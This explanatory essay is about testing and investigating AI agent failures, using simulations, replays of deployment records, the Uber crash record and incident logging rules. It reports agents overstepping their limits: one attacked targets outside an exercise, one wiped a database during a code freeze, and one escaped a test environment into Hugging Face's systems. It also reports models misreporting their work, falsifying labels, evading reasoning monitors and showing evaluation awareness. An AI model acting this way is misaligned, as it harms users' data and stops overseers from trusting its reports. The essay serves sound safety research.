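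Simulations can also overstate failures, because an agent that thinks nothing is real may be careless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated security exercises by UK AISI in which the model often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI does not know how much the model's suspicion contributed to the attacks. If the model attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then overstepped.

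Low failure rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs in one scenario. Across Apollo's tests, the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this high rate of awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

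The trend continued in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Discarding runs whose reasoning mentions a test is therefore becoming a less reliable remedy.

### Starting from deployment records

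Researchers can make a test resemble real use by starting it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation at a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response before its release. After the release, they could compare the behavior they had forecast from these responses with what the model did. By all three measures, the rate of evaluation awareness in the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

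The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covered the same misbehavior, the simulation was right about these changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

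That correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran the released model on conversations from its own deployment. Write S for its simulated rate on the old model's conversations, M for its simulated rate on its own, and R for its real rate. Then

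S/R = (S/M) × (M/R).

The first factor comes from using the old model's conversations, and the second comes from the simulated environment. The second factor was much larger for the worst forecasts. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the production version, and they have since corrected the difference.

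Companies other than OpenAI can also use this comparison. To check whether its simulator can be trusted, a company can run its current agent in the simulator, starting from recorded situations, and compare the results with what the agent did in real use. If the two disagree, the simulator's estimates for a new agent are unlikely to be more accurate.

OpenAI applied the method to agents by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra therefore had 53% fewer flagged runs (rough 95% interval 30% to 70%, if the two counts are independent). The simulated runs were mistaken for the originals 42.6% of the time.

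But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement. Astra may also have suspected a test without saying so, which could explain it.

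Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation built from past conversations will probably miss very rare failures. Those conversations also contain no examples of work that only the new model can do. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is still good enough for a rough independent check of a chatbot, but nobody has shown that the same approach would work for agents.

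### The Uber crash, second by second

Only incidents can directly show whether an agent fails in the ways a tree predicts. The best public record of a learning system's state during a fatal failure still comes from a car. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published what the system had recorded.

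| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
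| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The first visible error came at 5.6 seconds, when the radar first detected her. The designers had introduced the underlying fault earlier by not allowing for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The system took 4.4 seconds after first detecting her to predict that she would move into the car's path.

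The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so it began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact. A car at 44 miles per hour that brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 28 meters to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. By this simple calculation, immediate braking could still have prevented the collision 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds it was too late to prevent the collision, but immediate braking would have made the impact much slower.

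Two other protections failed. The safety operator was looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving.

The classifications in the record are intermediate results that show part of the system's state, so a branching rule could use them. For example, an analyst could build a tree that splits whenever a classification changes. But the table does not show why the network switched between "vehicle" and "other", or how often it did the same without anyone being hurt.

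### A database lost during a code freeze

The public record is much thinner for language-model agents. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, posted updates while building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. Lemkin was enthusiastic at first but later complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data. Lemkin then declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission.

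During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the platform would separate test databases from live ones.

The command is the first error that clearly led to the loss. Replit could have stopped it by enforcing the freeze in software or by denying the agent access to the live database. The last chance to prevent lasting harm came after the deletion, and the agent's false statement nearly caused it to be missed. The lasting harm was far smaller than at PocketOS, where the backups were lost too.

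These posts give the order of events but don't record the agent's individual steps. They don't show whether the instruction about the freeze was still in the model's context when it ran the command, or whether the harness had dropped it while condensing the context. The agent said afterwards that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, but as in the PocketOS incident, this is weaker evidence than a log. An observer also can't tell whether the agent would have respected the freeze in 99 out of 100 attempts or in none.

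### Which records an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions on a web page) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system, ideally access to the system itself, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident reports usually lack the most useful information, including the agent's reasoning and browsing history, because it may be sensitive.

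*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that reproducing a failure requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the random elements of the run, and that current testing software gives little help with any of these. An investigator also needs the model version, the full context and the state of the environment. A random sample of uneventful runs is also worth keeping, because nobody can tell from failures alone how often the same situation ended well.

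The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, to log events automatically. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. The amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the rules to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under a separate rule, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay since August 2025.

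A coding agent that wipes a small company's database may well fall outside the high-risk category. Even where the logging rule applies, it does not require random seeds or restorable checkpoints, so a company can comply and still be unable to rerun the failure. The law is also vague about what to do with the results. Jackson and colleagues note that the Act's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it.

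### Turning an incident into a test

With good enough records, an analyst can find out whether an incident was typical of the agent:

1. Rebuild the state shortly before the first suspected error.
2. Replay the recorded actions and check that the environment responds as it did at the time.
3. Run continuations with the same model version and fresh random numbers.
4. Count how many fail, and how many of those fail in the same way.

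If 120 of 200 continuations from the same state end in the deletion seen in the incident, the incident was typical of that state and is likely to recur when an agent reaches it. If 60 fail but only 2 of them by the observed path, a repair aimed at that path will leave most of the failures in place.

If only 3 of 200 reruns from the same state fail (1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%), the original run was unlucky. The product may still be dangerous, because if 10,000 runs a day reach such a state, a 1.5% failure rate means 150 failures a day. The original run should not count as one of the 200, because the analyst chose it for having failed.

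If none of 200 continuations fails, the true failure rate may be below about 2%, or the rebuilt state may lack whatever caused the original failure. Comparing the early steps of the continuations with those of the original run can help distinguish these cases. For example, if the original agent waited eight seconds for every file check and the copies get their results immediately, the rebuilt state is probably missing the server's load.

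Volvo and Uber ran similar tests after the Uber crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with the car's original emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles per hour in the other 3. Uber fed the recorded sensor data into revised software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Unlike a continuation, Uber's test was limited because the recorded data could not change in response to the car's braking.

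Developers of language models have begun to do the same in a looser way. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

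The 48% suggests that Sol's overstepping was not a one-off in situations of this kind. But this evaluation recreates the type of situation, not the saved state of the run that went wrong, so it can't show how likely that run's path was. The 0% is harder to interpret because OpenAI's monitor found significantly more reasoning about grading and oversight on a security test with a planted target than in the replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning of this kind was largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

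Incidents can also test the tree. In the disk-space example, the ordinary tree predicts 4.1 permanent losses in 1,000 runs and the dynamic tree predicts 6.4. The faulty dynamic tree, whose checkpoint left out the server's load, predicts only 0.25. Suppose the company observes four losses. If losses are independent, the probability of exactly four is about 0.20 under the ordinary tree, 0.12 under the dynamic tree and 0.00013 under the faulty one. The company can discard the faulty tree, but it can't choose between the other two from this count alone, which slightly favors the ordinary tree.

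The timing of listings in the logs can show whether the dynamic or ordinary tree fits better. If all four losses followed a late listing, the probability of that pattern under the dynamic tree is 0.98⁴, or 0.92. Under the ordinary tree, where the time of the listing makes no difference and half of the listings come late, it is 0.5⁴, or 0.06. Together, the count and the timing favor the dynamic tree by about nine to one. Even with only four losses, recording when each listing arrived can therefore add useful evidence to the count.
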